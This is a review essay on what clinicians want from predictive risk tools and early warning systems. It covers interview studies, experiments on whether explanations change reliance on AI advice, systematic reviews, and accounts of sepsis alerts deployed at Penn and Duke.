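*Factors Influencing Clinician Trust in Predictive Clinical Decision Support Systems* (Schwartz, George and colleagues, 2022) reports interviews with eight nurses, eight physicians and a physician assistant at two US hospitals. The hospitals were already using CONCERN, an early warning system that shows a green, yellow or red circle beside each patient's name. Clicking the circle opens a dashboard that shows the five categories of input behind the prediction and how important each was for that patient.

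The clinicians wanted to know how the model worked in general and what had changed a particular patient's colour. CONCERN already offered some of this information, with reasons one click away, but several clinicians still understood it poorly. Schwartz and colleagues suggest that this was partly because the pandemic limited training and left staff with little time.

Many of the clinicians were looking for the one abnormal value that had turned CONCERN's circle yellow or red. An explanation that named a single cause would have been easier to use but false, because CONCERN predicts deterioration largely from how nurses document their work, including how often they record vital signs and write notes. Nurses tend to do both more often when a patient worries them.

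Knowing the inputs also gave some users reasons to doubt the score. One nurse objected that the frequency of her notes could not reveal much, because she wrote one per shift whether or not anything had happened. Others said they had changed, or would change, their documentation to make the score match their own impression of the patient. If many nurses did this, the model would be scoring records unlike those it was trained on.

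Some clinicians who treated CONCERN as one piece of information among many did not want a detailed explanation. This seems reasonable, since a coloured circle that only prompts a second look needs less justification than one used to decide who goes to intensive care.

Even a simple score can seem opaque. For *Clinician perspectives and recommendations regarding design of clinical prediction models*, Blythe, Naicker and colleagues (2024) interviewed eight nurses and seven doctors at two Brisbane hospitals that used Q-ADDS. This early warning system converts vital signs such as pulse and blood pressure into a score from 0 to 8 or more, and each level requires a set response. Nurses had received training in it but complained that nobody at the hospital seemed to understand how it produced its scores. Doctors wanted to see how strongly each input affected the score and in which direction. They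 also wanted the patient's medications and recent vital signs on the same screen.

One junior doctor wanted to discount a finding that was not worrying in a particular patient and see the new score. Babic and colleagues similarly suggested letting clinicians change the inputs and run the model again. Changing the inputs would also help clinicians account for information the score leaves out, such as a lung disease that keeps a patient's oxygen level permanently low.

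In *The Role of Explanations in AI-Generated Alerts* (2026), Rahman, Delaforce and colleagues examined what happens when explanations conflict. They showed seven doctors and seven nurses from Australian intensive care units a prototype that predicts deterioration up to eight hours ahead. Each prediction came with its three main factors, worked out by two methods. For one patient, the first method put the vital sign that had triggered the alarm at the top of its list, while the second did not list it.

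The disagreement did not worry the participants much, as long as the prediction was accurate. Six of the 14 said they trusted accurate predictions more than accurate explanations. One senior nurse would take a warning seriously even if the explanation was "not that great", because it was the staff's job anyway to find out what was wrong with the patient.

However, both predictions in the exercise were correct, so the study could not show how clinicians would treat a convincing explanation for a false alarm. There is some reason to worry, because 12 of the 14 said they trusted a tool more when it matched their thinking, and an explanation can match a clinician's thinking but be wrong about what the model did.

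Participants expected explanations to be most useful to junior staff and in complicated cases. Rahman and colleagues conclude that explanations matter most when a tool is new and less once clinicians have learned how reliable it is. That is plausible, but participants were interviewed only once, about a prototype, so the conclusion rests on their expectations rather than on an observed decline.

### Trends over time

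A single percentage doesn't show whether a patient's risk is rising or falling. A patient whose risk has risen from 10% to 40% since the morning is probably in more danger than one whose risk has fallen from 60% to 40%, but a clinician given only the current number sees "40%" for both.

Clinicians asked for trends in both the score and the measurements behind it. A registrar in Brisbane called the trend "the biggest thing" in a patient's data, because a fast pulse may be normal for one patient and new for another. Ten of 14 intensive care clinicians in Australia wanted information they could act on, such as physiological trends. One senior nurse thought it was useless to display length of stay as a factor, since everyone knows that patients who stay longer have more complications.

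Barry, Purdue and colleagues (2026), in *Needs and barriers of healthcare teams to implement real-time AI*, heard similar requests from 14 nurses, physicians and other staff in a cardiothoracic intensive care unit, which treats patients after heart and lung surgery. Over three days in November 2023, the researchers asked about a proposed system that would predict complications such as kidney injury and stroke. They did not show a prototype. One critical care physician wanted to watch the risk change in real time and said a rapid change would be more concerning.

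A risk-only tool could meet part of this demand by plotting a patient's earlier risk estimates. Clinicians could then see when the risk began to rise and check the medical record for what happened at that time.

### Evidence and experience

Clinicians also wanted proof that a tool works, but they wanted different kinds. One physician interviewed about CONCERN wanted a peer-reviewed study. Another said a colleague's story of a patient saved by an early warning would be very persuasive. In the study by Rahman and colleagues, nine of the 14 participants said evidence or clinical usefulness influenced their trust. One, a doctor, said they would trust a system more quickly if it had consistently outperformed clinicians in a similar hospital.

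Clinicians may not look up the evidence. None of the 17 people Schwartz and colleagues interviewed asked for a measure of accuracy until the interviewer brought it up, although they then agreed that one would be helpful. They mostly judged CONCERN by whether it matched their own impression of the patient. A physician in the cardiothoracic unit expected to trust the developers' figures for a new system at first, then decide after a couple of months whether it seemed that accurate in use.

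A tool can't easily prove useful to clinicians who judge it by how well it matches their own assessment. The cardiothoracic staff insisted that a system must add something to what they already knew, which it can do only by drawing attention to a patient they are not yet worried about. They are least inclined to believe it then, because its prediction conflicts with their judgment. A record of how past disagreements turned out would help. The emergency physicians discussed below asked for this kind of feedback on what happened to their patients after they used a risk tool.

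### Thresholds and next steps

Barry and colleagues also asked how high a risk should be before it triggers an alert, and the answers ranged from 75% to 100%. One nurse doubted that she would care about a 50% chance of a complication, because so much else was going on.

These figures are demanding. The decision threshold is H / (H + B), where H is the harm of a needless alert and B is the benefit of a justified one. A threshold of 75% therefore makes sense only if the harm is three times the benefit, which is hard to believe of a stroke warning that leads only to an extra examination. A well-calibrated model would also rarely give a risk as high as 75% for an uncommon complication, so most patients who went on to have it would never trigger an alert.

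The participants may have been thinking more about false alarms than about patients' risks. All 14 brought up alarm fatigue, the tendency to stop noticing alarms when there are too many. A nurse estimated that about 85% of the unit's existing alarms were false, and staff had to check every one. Some participants also spoke of the model's "confidence" where others spoke of the chance of an event. The same confusion had arisen with the artery disease tool. Hospitals should ask clinicians about thresholds, but should not adopt their numbers without question.

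Many clinicians wanted to know what to do once a patient's risk score passed the threshold. A nursing coordinator in the cardiothoracic unit asked whether the system would recommend blood tests or more blood pressure medication. One physician using CONCERN wanted a rule that linked each range of scores to an action. Others were satisfied with a prompt to read the chart or visit the patient.

In Brisbane, what clinicians wanted depended on their job. Doctors found the Q-ADDS score arbitrary and would have preferred the probability of a specific event, such as respiratory failure. Nurses were more interested in how they should respond to each score, and a senior nurse said that few clinicians, especially beginners, think in probabilities. Nurses there receive the alerts and pass them on, while doctors decide on treatment, so Blythe and colleagues recommend giving each group output suited to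 its tasks. The same hospital may therefore need an assistive format for doctors and a directive one for nurses.

For *An Evaluation of Clinician and Informatician Perspectives on Medication Harm Risk Prediction*, Lam, Barras and colleagues (2026) interviewed 11 pharmacists, six doctors and five health informaticians at three Queensland hospitals. The interviews covered AIME-Frail, a tool that ranks patients by their risk of harm from medicines so that pharmacists can review the highest-risk patients first. Participants wanted to know how the tool calculated its scores and wanted a standard response to each score. They also asked for thresholds suited to each specialty and a way to override a score and report why.

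Being able to override a standard response matters because the response cannot account for everything a clinician knows. For example, a pharmacist might move a patient down the list after learning that a colleague had reviewed the same medicines that morning.

### Emergency physicians and heart failure

Some physicians are comfortable with a number even when they barely understand where it comes from. Sax, Sturmer and colleagues (2022), in *Barriers and Opportunities Regarding Implementation*, studied emergency physicians at three Kaiser Permanente hospitals in northern California. The researchers were planning a tool to estimate the 30-day risk of a serious event in patients with acute heart failure. They interviewed eight physicians and then surveyed 103, of whom 67 replied. Only 8% disagreed that they would be comfortable using a machine-learning model to help with decisions after learning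 how it worked.

The 8% excludes people who gave a neutral answer. Under the terms of the question, respondents would also receive education about the model beforehand, which is a general explanation, though much less than a list of reasons for each patient. One interviewee would not have minded a black box if they had some education about it and it erred on the side of caution.

These physicians wanted the number to help them decide whether to admit a patient with heart failure or send the patient home, mostly for patients at low or moderate risk. It could also persuade a reluctant colleague to admit someone, or protect the physician legally if a discharged patient came to harm. To make the number easier to interpret, the physicians asked for a risk category beside the exact figure, and one suggested adding the average risk of similar patients.

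The same group tried the tool in two emergency departments for three months in 2023. Casey, Reed and colleagues (2023), in *Physicians' Perceptions of Clinical Decision Support to Treat Patients With Heart Failure*, interviewed seven physicians there and received survey replies from 51 of 76. Several interviewees valued having a discrete risk they could share with patients and other doctors, and nearly all said a "high risk" label would make them reassess a patient they had meant to discharge. One objected that no physician would tell a patient they had just met how likely they were to die within a month.

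The interviewees had a limited understanding of the model, but several trusted their department's leaders and some knew the researchers personally. One needed no further information because of where the tool came from. Trust in colleagues had apparently replaced an explanation, which might not happen with an outside vendor's product. The tool also showed the patient's heart tests and medications on one screen and recommended treatment, so the interviewees were not endorsing a percentage alone.

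### Imagined tools and tools in use

Clinicians may want a proposed tool to come with standard responses that they would resent in daily work. The participants who heard about AIME-Frail cited Q-ADDS as a good example of a score with such responses. But in the Brisbane interviews, where everyone used Q-ADDS, those responses were a major source of frustration. Every experienced nurse complained that staff were learning to react to scores instead of thinking about the patient. Some nurses had failed to act on their own suspicions because the score was still below the threshold. A junior doctor described getting calls at night about patients whose blood pressure was always low and had dipped just below 90. The two studies asked different people about different tasks, but the contrast is a good reason to let clinicians use a tool before asking what they want from it. Several people interviewed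 about AIME-Frail said they found it hard to comment on something they had not seen.

Clinicians may also approve of a tool without using it. In the heart-failure pilot, 94% of survey respondents agreed that the tool would improve patients' outcomes, but only 61% had ever used it. A lack of reasons for the prediction was probably not the main obstacle, since only 41% agreed that the tool was easy to find in the record system.

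The way researchers recruit and question clinicians may make the answers more favourable. Participants volunteered, and clinicians who dislike such software had less reason to do so. A member of the team behind CONCERN interviewed its users, and a developer of the heart-failure model conducted the interviews about its planned use, so clinicians may have softened their criticism out of politeness.

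Interviews are also a poor way to find out whether a clinician would follow a wrong prediction, because few people would expect to do so. The CONCERN users were well aware of the system's shortcomings and gave no sign of relying on it too much, but Schwartz and colleagues cite an earlier study in which clinicians trusted incorrect recommendations.

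## What changes when the same prediction comes with an explanation?

Clinicians who say in interviews that they want explanations might not decide any differently if they had them. Researchers can test this by comparing clinicians' decisions when the same prediction comes with and without an explanation. An explanation could lead clinicians to follow predictions more closely, or it could help them tell good predictions from bad ones. Clinicians who simply follow the software more closely make better decisions when it is right and worse ones when it is wrong, so patients benefit only if the software is usually more accurate than the clinician.

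Few of these experiments use a risk score. Many use medical images, which have a correct diagnosis to compare answers with, and some use drug doses. Clinicians may respond differently to a percentage.

### Moving towards the prediction

The weight of advice compares two estimates from the same person, one made before seeing the advice and one made after:

weight of advice = (first estimate − final estimate) / (first estimate − advice)

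A doctor who ignores the software scores 0, and one who adopts its figure scores 1. The measure is erratic when the doctor's first estimate is close to the software's. If the doctor starts at 60% and the software gives 58%, a one-point shift towards the software's figure scores 0.5. A high score doesn't show good judgement either, because the formula doesn't include patient outcomes.

In *The influence of explainable vs non-explainable clinical decision support systems*, Laxar, Eitenberger and colleagues (2023) used this measure with a survival probability. Their 32 participants were anaesthetists and intensive care doctors at the Medical University of Vienna, 21 of them still in training. Each had four hours to review the paper records of 59 real patients and decide who should get a scarce intensive care bed. For each patient, the doctor estimated the chance of survival with intensive care,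 saw the software's estimate, reviewed the record and gave a final estimate. The doctor then chose between intensive care and palliative care.

The researchers told the doctors that two independent AI systems would advise them, but both systems gave the same survival probability, from a formula based on an existing score for COVID-19 patients. One of them added a chart of the factors that had supposedly influenced the result most. For each patient, doctors saw one of the two systems, chosen at random.

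Laxar and colleagues expected doctors to give more weight to predictions that came with an explanation, but the doctors did not. The median weight of advice was 0.31 with the explanation and 0.35 without it. If explanations made no difference, a gap at least this large would occur by chance in about one experiment in nine (p = 0.115). Doctors kept their original estimate in 30% of cases, and in the rest they typically moved about halfway toward the prediction.

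The median shift was only 4 percentage points, but each extra point of estimated survival was associated with 16% higher odds of admission to intensive care. For a patient with a 50% chance of admission, four extra points would correspond to a chance of about 64%.

The doctors' stated trust in the two systems differed much more than their reliance on them. In February 2023, the researchers asked the doctors to recall how much they had trusted each system. The median rating was 7 out of 10 for the system with explanations and 4 for the one without (p = 0.007), although both had given the same probabilities. However, the sessions had taken place 8 to 14 months earlier, and only the doctors who remembered gave ratings. At the end of the sessions, median trust in the software as a whole was 4.

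The explanations were also made up. The chart mixed real and fictional factors, and the researchers generated all the values at random, so the experiment cannot show what an accurate explanation would have done. Some doctors questioned the factors, and a doctor who noticed that the reasons did not fit the patient had grounds to discount the advice. Such doubts could have cancelled out any extra weight that the chart gave the prediction in other cases. The experiment does suggest that adding something that looks like an explanation is not enough to make doctors follow a probability much more closely. It was large enough to detect a difference of about 0.2 in the weight of advice, but it could have missed a smaller one.

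If the recalled ratings are accurate, the doctors trusted a system more because it showed them random values. In *When Reasoning looks like Hidden Understanding*, Lack, Tikhomirov and colleagues (2026) cite earlier research suggesting the same effect and warn that the mere presence of an apparent explanation may create trust even when its content is random.

### Drug doses and hospital admissions

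In *Quantifying the impact of AI recommendations with explanations on prescription decision making*, Nagendran, Festor and colleagues (2023) studied AI recommendations for drug doses rather than risk scores. They asked 86 intensive care doctors to prescribe fluid and a vasopressor, a drug that raises blood pressure, for patients with sepsis. Each doctor worked through 16 cases under four conditions: no advice, the doses other doctors had prescribed, an AI recommendation, or an AI recommendation with a simple display of the most important inputs.

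The AI recommendation clearly influenced doctors' prescriptions, but adding an explanation had no further measurable effect. Doctors who saw the recommendation alone prescribed fluid doses that differed by an average of 90 millilitres an hour from those prescribed for the same patients by doctors who had no advice. With the explanation, the difference was 85 millilitres an hour. For the vasopressor, it was 0.05 micrograms per kilogram per minute with or without the explanation.

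The doctors rated the explanations' usefulness at about 2 out of 5, and their ratings did not correlate with how closely they followed the explained recommendations. Nagendran and colleagues therefore doubt that self-reports can validly assess explanations. They suggest that the recommendation alone may already have influenced the doctors as much as any advice could, or that the explanation was too basic. Several doctors objected that the listed inputs made no physiological sense. Because nobody knows the best dose for such patients, the experiment could not show whether the doctors were right to change their prescriptions.

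In *Assessing the communication gap*, 23 health professionals, most of whom had asked for feature contributions, then tried CORONET, a tool that helps staff decide whether to admit patients who have both cancer and COVID-19. CORONET gives a severity score from 0 to 3 and recommends discharge below 1 and admission above it, so even the version without explanations includes advice. Participants first decided on five invented patients using the score and recommendation. For five others, they also saw a SHAP chart of feature contributions and a plot showing where the patient's score fell among those of earlier patients.

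*Assessing the communication gap between AI models and healthcare professionals* reports no significant change in trust, satisfaction or understanding when an explanation was added. Individual views did change, but in both directions. About a third of participants were more satisfied with the explained version, while nearly a quarter were less satisfied. When the tool agreed with their own decision, 22% felt more reassured than before and 35% felt less reassured. The explained version was most promising when participants were unsure what to do. About half found it more helpful in these cases and 22% found it less helpful, a difference that narrowly missed statistical significance. With only 23 participants, the study could easily have missed a modest benefit.

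A familiar risk scale to check a prediction against might be more useful to doctors than an explanation. In a study of a tool that predicts type 2 diabetes, doctors assessed the model's output alone, with an established risk scale called FINDRISK, and with both the scale and an explanation. The researchers concluded that without the scale, doctors trusted the software blindly. They based this on whether doctors said they agreed with each result, understood it and found it useful. Doctors never saw the explanation without the scale, so the study could not show the effect of an explanation alone.

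### Appropriate reliance

None of these results shows whether clinicians followed the right predictions. *The human factor in explainable artificial intelligence* (Nicolson, Bradburn and colleagues, 2025) asked clinicians to judge the age of a fetus from an ultrasound image. It measured appropriate reliance by comparing each clinician's own estimate with the model's. Suppose the true age is 200 days and a clinician first estimates 180. Ignoring a model estimate of 195 would be under-reliance, and relying on a model estimate of 230 would be over-reliance.

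Nine sonographers and an obstetric registrar judged 65 images in each of three stages. They worked alone at first, then saw the model's estimates, and finally saw explanations as well, which compared parts of the image with images from the model's training data. Their average error fell from 23.5 days to 15.7 when they saw the estimates. Adding explanations brought it to 14.3, but that further improvement was not statistically significant. With explanations, the share of appropriate decisions rose from 65.8% to 69.2% and the weight of advice from 0.65 to 0.71, but neither change was significant. Explanations made the participants slightly more confident in their own estimates, but did not increase their trust in the model.

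The model's average error was 9.4 days, so on average the participants would have done better by copying it. They were judging by eye, which sonographers are not trained to do because they normally take measurements. Clinicians may be less willing to defer to a model when they estimate a risk in their own specialty.

Participants also varied widely around the averages. One agreed with the model on 49% of images before seeing explanations and 98% afterwards, while another dropped from 97% to 69%. Participants who found the explanations helpful tended to improve, whereas in the drug-dose experiment rated usefulness had no connection with behaviour. Nothing the researchers recorded beforehand, including experience and opinions of AI, predicted who would benefit, though ten participants are too few to settle that question.

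Appropriate reliance is harder to measure for a risk score than for an estimate of fetal age, which can be compared with the true age. A single patient's outcome cannot prove a probability right or wrong. If a tool gives a patient a 20% risk of sepsis and the patient develops it, the prediction may still have been good, because one in five such patients should develop sepsis. Researchers can avoid this problem by inventing a patient for whom they know the model will fail.

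### When the software is wrong

The CORONET study included two patients who needed admission because of their cancer or its treatment. The model accounts only for the severity of COVID-19, so it recommended discharge for both. Eight of the 23 participants (35%) overrode this recommendation for the patient they saw without an explanation, and 12 (52%) did so for the patient they saw with one.

This is weak evidence that the explanation helped, because it comes from one patient in each condition, and the cases with explanations always came later, when participants had already used the tool five times. The SHAP chart also covered only the model's inputs, while the danger came from something the model did not include.

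Judging by decision times, participants may have skimmed explanations that supported what they already thought and studied only those that did not. When they agreed with CORONET, they took a median of 38 seconds to decide with an explanation and 48 without. When they disagreed, they took 84 seconds with an explanation and 61 without, although this difference could be due to chance. Practice could also explain the faster agreement.

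*Measuring the Impact of AI in the Diagnosis of Hospitalized Patients* (Jabbour, Fouhey and colleagues, 2023) reports a much larger test with deliberately biased models. The participants were hospital doctors, nurse practitioners and physician assistants in 13 US states. Of these, 226 saw AI predictions with explanations and 231 saw predictions alone (*The Hospitalist*). They read nine cases of acute respiratory failure and judged how likely it was that pneumonia, heart failure or chronic obstructive pulmonary disease was the cause (HealthDay News, 2023). Two of the cases came without AI predictions to provide a baseline.

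According to Patient Safety Learning's summary of the study (2023), clinicians were 4.4 percentage points more accurate when they saw a standard model's predictions with explanations than when they had no AI. This comparison does not show how much the explanations contributed. Accuracy fell by 11.3 points when clinicians saw a biased model's predictions, and explanations did not prevent the harm. The explanations were based on images, and a list of clinical measurements might have made the bias easier to spot.

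Marzyeh Ghassemi, who had warned that explanations could make people trust a tool too much, later co-wrote *Explainable AI as a Double-Edged Sword in Dermatology* (Xu, Hu and colleagues, 2025), which appeared in *Nature Medicine* in August 2026. In one of the paper's experiments, 623 people without medical training judged whether photographs of skin showed a melanoma or a harmless mole. Each person judged 12 images, first alone and then with AI, or the other way round. The AI was wrong about two of the 12 images.

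Some participants saw only the AI's diagnosis and its confidence. Others also saw a heat map of the image regions that influenced the diagnosis, a set of similar images, or reasons written by a large language model. The table shows the change in participants' accuracy, in percentage points.

| What participants saw | AI right | AI wrong | All images |
|---|---|---|---|
| Diagnosis and confidence only | +8.6 | −14.6 | +4.8 |
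| With a heat map | +9.5 | −15.3 | +5.5 |
| With similar images | +10.9 | −17.0 | +6.3 |
| With written reasons | +13.4 | −21.1 | +7.7 |

Compared with the diagnosis alone, written reasons added 4.8 points to the gain when the AI was right and 6.5 points to the loss when it was wrong. They still produced the largest overall improvement because the AI was right about ten of every 12 images. If the effects stayed the same but the AI's accuracy fell below about 58%, people would do better without the written reasons. The reasons apparently made people more willing to follow the AI without making them better at judging it. Participants trusted written reasons more than heat maps or similar images even when dermatologists had rated the explanations as poor.

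The 153 primary care physicians in the other experiment had the harder task of naming a skin disease from a photograph alone. Without help, their first answer was right only 11.5% of the time. AI raised this by 21.5 percentage points on average. The improvement was 25.8 points with the bare diagnosis and 17.7 with written reasons, a difference that could be due to chance (p = 0.268). This uncertainty weakens the claim in Zewe's MIT article, *The benefits of medical AI assistance vary based on user expertise*, that clinicians performed best without an explanation.

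Wrong predictions hardly reduced the physicians' accuracy, whichever type of explanation came with them. Xu told Zewe that clinicians already have a diagnosis in mind and check the AI against their training, so they catch bad explanations. But these physicians' accuracy was also low to begin with, and someone who would have answered wrongly anyway does no worse by copying the AI's wrong answer.

The same problem affects the experiment's measure of deference. Xu and colleagues called participants deferential if they correctly diagnosed only images that the AI also got right. Each physician saw about two or three images that the AI got wrong. A physician who ignored the AI completely and had an 11.5% chance of diagnosing each of these correctly would still count as deferential roughly three times in four.

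A comparison with 320 medical students better supports the idea that expertise protects against bad advice. The students did the same task as the physicians and followed the AI more, whether it was right or wrong. But practising doctors can also be easy to mislead. Nagendran and colleagues cite a study of 50 general practitioners in which only 10% disagreed with wrong AI advice about a skin problem.

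### Experiments in which explanations helped

*Non-task expert physicians benefit from correct explainable AI advice when reviewing X-rays* (Gaube, Suresh and colleagues, 2023) reports the clearest benefit in an experiment with physicians. Radiologists and doctors in internal or emergency medicine diagnosed patients from chest X-rays with written advice, which came either alone or with a mark on the image showing where the problem was. The mark raised the accuracy of the doctors who were not radiologists by 5.66% (p = 0.042). Radiologists improved by 3.41%, which was not statistically significant. They may have benefited too, since the two gains are similar and radiologists made few errors to begin with.

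All the advice in the experiment was correct, so anything that led doctors to follow it would have raised their accuracy. The experiment could not show whether the marks would have helped them reject bad advice. Besides explaining a diagnosis, a mark on an X-ray shows a less experienced doctor where to look. A list of the factors behind a patient's risk score might not help as directly.

Kraft, Theissler and colleagues (2025), in *Assessing the Real-World Utility of Explainable AI for Arousal Diagnostics*, found a larger benefit among eight professionals who score sleep recordings. The participants marked arousals, brief interruptions of sleep that help doctors diagnose conditions such as sleep apnoea. When they used AI to check scoring they had already done, they performed about 30% better with a transparent version than with a black box. Seven of the eight said they would adopt the system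 with minor changes or none.

Some of the improvement may not have come from seeing the AI's reasons. The transparent version showed the model's confidence and decision threshold as well as feature contributions. The researchers judged performance against the clinical standard used to train the AI, so agreeing more with the AI would tend to raise a participant's score. The transparent version took longer to use. Most participants preferred having the AI's help from the start, which was faster than using it as a later check.

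*Explainable AI decision support improves accuracy during telehealth strep throat screening* (Gomez, Smith and colleagues, 2024) describes a study of 121 clinicians who treated patients remotely. They judged from symptoms and a photograph whether a patient had a bacterial throat infection. They first used the Centor score, a familiar checklist that gives a probability, and then an AI prediction with one of three kinds of supporting information. They made more accurate judgements with the AI and agreed with it more often than with the Centor score, but they said they trusted the AI less and ordered more tests to confirm its results.

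The explanations may have had little to do with this result. No participant saw the AI's prediction without supporting information, and the AI was always right. It also gave a positive or negative answer, while the Centor score gave infected patients a probability of only 11% to 17%. A clinician could easily read 15% as "probably not infected", even though it was high for that score. The experiment may therefore show the advantage of a definite answer over a probability.

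### What the systematic reviews found

*How Explainable Artificial Intelligence Can Increase or Decrease Clinicians' Trust in AI* (Rosenbacke, Melhus and colleagues, 2024) screened 778 articles and found ten that measured the effect of explanations on clinicians' trust. Five reported greater trust and three found no effect. In the other two, the result depended on factors such as the form of the explanation. All ten had at least a moderate risk of bias.

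The count makes the evidence look more favourable than it is. One of the five positive studies did not clearly report how many clinicians took part or how it measured trust. Another, with 295 physicians in Taiwan, found that those who considered AI results more explainable were more inclined to trust them, but this does not show that explanations caused the trust. One of the three studies that found no effect had only two physicians. The search ended in March 2023, before most of the larger experiments on reliance appeared.

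The review also describes a study by Naiseh and colleagues on chemotherapy prescriptions, which involved 41 practitioners. They were more inclined to accept recommendations that came with explanations, but the explanations did not help them identify incorrect recommendations. For a hospital, this is worse than if explanations had no effect, because staff would follow the software's mistakes more often.

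A more recent review, *Which explainable AI methods in medical imaging are clinically impactful?* (2026), rated only eight of its studies (15.7%) as having a low risk of bias. In one of these, 35 neurosurgeons read brain scans. Their accuracy was 82.5% without AI, 87.7% with its predictions and 88.5% with heat maps added, but the gain from the heat maps was not significant. The sonographers had also benefited mostly from the prediction itself.

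Another of the eight compared three kinds of explanation among 118 people. Counterfactuals, which show how an input would have to change to alter the result, did best on understanding, trust and satisfaction. But the participants were not experts, and in the skin cancer experiment people without medical training were the most easily misled.

### Why the results differ

Some of the disagreement comes from differences in the explanations. An explanation helps a clinician judge a prediction only if some part of it would look different when the prediction is wrong. Heat maps often don't meet this condition, because they can highlight the correct part of an image even when the diagnosis is wrong. The random values in Vienna contained no such information. Several of the explanations came from methods that may misdescribe the model, which makes them less useful for spotting its mistakes. Kraft and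 colleagues mention an experiment in which radiologists did better with explanations that pointed to features of the image than with those based on typical examples. The radiologists were largely unaware of how much the type of explanation had influenced them.

Adding an explanation has no effect if clinicians don't read it. In interviews that Rosenbacke and colleagues describe, physicians and pharmacists skipped explanations that seemed long, redundant or irrelevant, or used them only to confirm what they already thought. Designers can shorten explanations, but a short one may leave out the detail that would expose an error.

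People who know less about a task have more to gain from advice but are less able to recognise bad reasons. Experts can check the reasons but may not need them when the prediction is right. This would explain why explanations raised accuracy among non-radiologists, who saw only correct advice, but increased lay people's errors when the AI was wrong. However, years in the job are a poor measure of how well someone knows a particular task. In Vienna, the weight of advice did not differ significantly between trainees and qualified specialists.

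Explanations may have benefits that don't appear under time pressure. The doctors in Vienna spent about three minutes on their first patient and two and a half on their last, which left little time to study a chart of factors. The sleep specialists took longer with explanations and performed better. But the Vienna doctors had a realistic amount of time for triage, so an explanation that works only when clinicians have longer would be of little use there.

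In the skin disease experiment, showing physicians the AI's answer before they made their own diagnosis also increased the share of deferential physicians by 19 percentage points among those who saw written reasons, but did not change physicians' final accuracy overall. Xu and colleagues recommend that clinicians commit to a diagnosis before they see the software's. The sleep specialists who used AI to check their finished work followed a similar procedure. But an early warning system cannot easily work this way, because it is meant to alert staff to patients they have not yet thought about.

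Studies probably disagree mainly because they measure different outcomes. When researchers ask clinicians about trust, explanations often seem to help. When they measure how much clinicians change their decisions, the effect is usually small or absent, and when they include wrong predictions, explanations rarely help clinicians reject them. A study that uses only correct advice can report higher accuracy even if clinicians have only become more likely to follow whatever the tool recommends.

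In these experiments, the researchers also put the prediction in front of every participant, but a clinician on a ward can leave a dashboard closed. An explanation that hardly changes a decision might still persuade a doctor to open the tool or keep using it, but an experiment lasting a few hours cannot measure that.

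## What happened when hospitals put risk alerts in front of staff?

Three US health systems that used machine learning to warn staff about sepsis have published detailed accounts of how staff responded. In Philadelphia, few doctors found the alerts helpful. At Duke, the nurses who monitored the scores came to trust them, but the emergency physicians had reservations. At Johns Hopkins, staff answered nearly nine alerts in ten. None of the three compared the same alert with and without reasons, and the alerts also differed in accuracy, timing and the work they created.

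### Early Warning System 2.0 in Philadelphia

The University of Pennsylvania Health System built Early Warning System 2.0 to predict severe sepsis and septic shock in patients outside intensive care. *A Machine Learning Algorithm to Predict Severe Sepsis and Septic Shock* (Giannini, Ginestra and colleagues, 2019) describes a model of 100 decision trees that used 587 features from each patient's record. To limit the burden on staff, the developers set the cut-off to produce about ten alerts a day across three hospitals. At that setting, the model caught only 26% of cases, but 29% of the patients it flagged had severe sepsis or septic shock, compared with roughly 3% of patients overall.

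When a patient's risk passed the cut-off, the nurse received an alert in the health record. The patient's provider (a physician, nurse practitioner or physician assistant) and the critical care nurse who coordinated emergency responses received text messages. The alert displayed recent laboratory results and 48 hours of vital signs, but it did not make clear which of them had triggered it. The hospitals asked the team to assess the patient at the bedside but did not require any particular treatment.

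In a companion study, also from 2019, Jennifer Ginestra and colleagues surveyed staff about 362 alerts over six weeks. 180 nurses and 107 providers replied to the first questionnaire within six hours of the alert. About 40% of the nurses found the alert helpful, compared with about 15% of the providers. Roughly 30% of the nurses but fewer than 10% of the providers said it had changed the patient's care. More than half of each group said it had not changed their view of the patient's risk. Dissatisfied staff said the alerts responded to irrelevant findings or to abnormalities they already knew about. Those who liked the alerts mentioned better team communication and more frequent monitoring.

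The effects on care were small too. Giannini and colleagues compared 2,137 patients who triggered an alert with 1,540 whom the model had flagged during an earlier period, when it ran without alerting staff. With alerts, the share of patients who had a lactate test (a blood test used to detect sepsis) within three hours rose from 8.0% to 11.7%. The share who received a rapid infusion of fluid rose from 21.7% to 25.5%. Antibiotic use and mortality did not change.

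Patients who went to intensive care got there sooner, after a median of 8 hours instead of 16, although the proportion transferred stayed about the same. Most of this improvement came from patients whom staff had not yet tested or treated for infection, which suggests that the alert was most useful when it gave staff new information. The comparison was not randomised, however, so other changes at the hospitals could have contributed.

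Giannini and colleagues suspected that the model's opacity had reduced trust, but they thought the most important problem might be that the alerts mostly repeated what clinicians had already predicted. They also blamed the lack of a prescribed response and the timing of the alerts. Only 11% of flagged patients met the study's criteria for severe sepsis or septic shock when the alert fired, and 30% met them within 48 hours, so staff who went to the bedside often found a patient who seemed stable.

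The hospitals' previous alert, Early Warning System 1.0, offers a rough comparison. It relied on a standard set of signs of inflammation, such as fever and a fast pulse, which any clinician could have checked by hand. About 40% of nurses found it helpful, much the same as for the machine-learning version that replaced it. Among providers, a third found the older system helpful, about twice as many as later liked the new one. The new system's opacity could explain why providers preferred the older one, though the two surveys were timed differently and many staff did not reply to either. Even so, *Clinicians Are Skeptical of Early Warning Systems for Sepsis* reports that fewer than a third of respondents thought the older alert improved care, and that staff described about 80% of patients as stable both before and after it.

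### Sepsis Watch at Duke

Duke University Hospital introduced a deep learning model, Sepsis Watch, in its emergency department. Every hour, the model estimated each patient's chance of meeting the criteria for sepsis within the next four hours. The screen showed each patient as a coloured card, black for those who already met the criteria and red, orange or yellow for high, medium or low risk, but did not explain the colours.

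The emergency physicians usually heard the results by telephone. A rapid response nurse in another part of the hospital watched the screen, read the chart of any patient with a black or red card, and called the physician in charge. If the physician agreed that sepsis was likely, the nurse made sure the emergency team ordered and completed the standard tests and treatments.

For *Integrating a Machine Learning System Into Clinical Workflows* (2020), Sandhu, Lin and colleagues interviewed eight of these nurses and seven emergency physicians, starting four months after the launch. Neither group felt able to judge the model's validity. Before the launch, the hospital had given both groups figures on its overall accuracy and shown them past cases in which it detected sepsis hours before the diagnosis. After that, they judged it mainly by experience.

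The nurses' experience was mostly good, and they considered the model more accurate than the warning score they had used before. They saw patients with red cards turn out to have sepsis, and some nurses later recognised those patients in intensive care. The project team also sent the nurses data on the programme's success.

The physicians trusted it less, partly because of cases they remembered. One had sent at least two patients to intensive care without receiving a call about them, but had received calls about patients who were short of breath because of chronic lung disease. Another had noticed that ordering blood cultures reliably led to a call an hour later. Doctors order blood cultures when they are considering an infection, so the model was probably basing these warnings on the physician's own suspicion.

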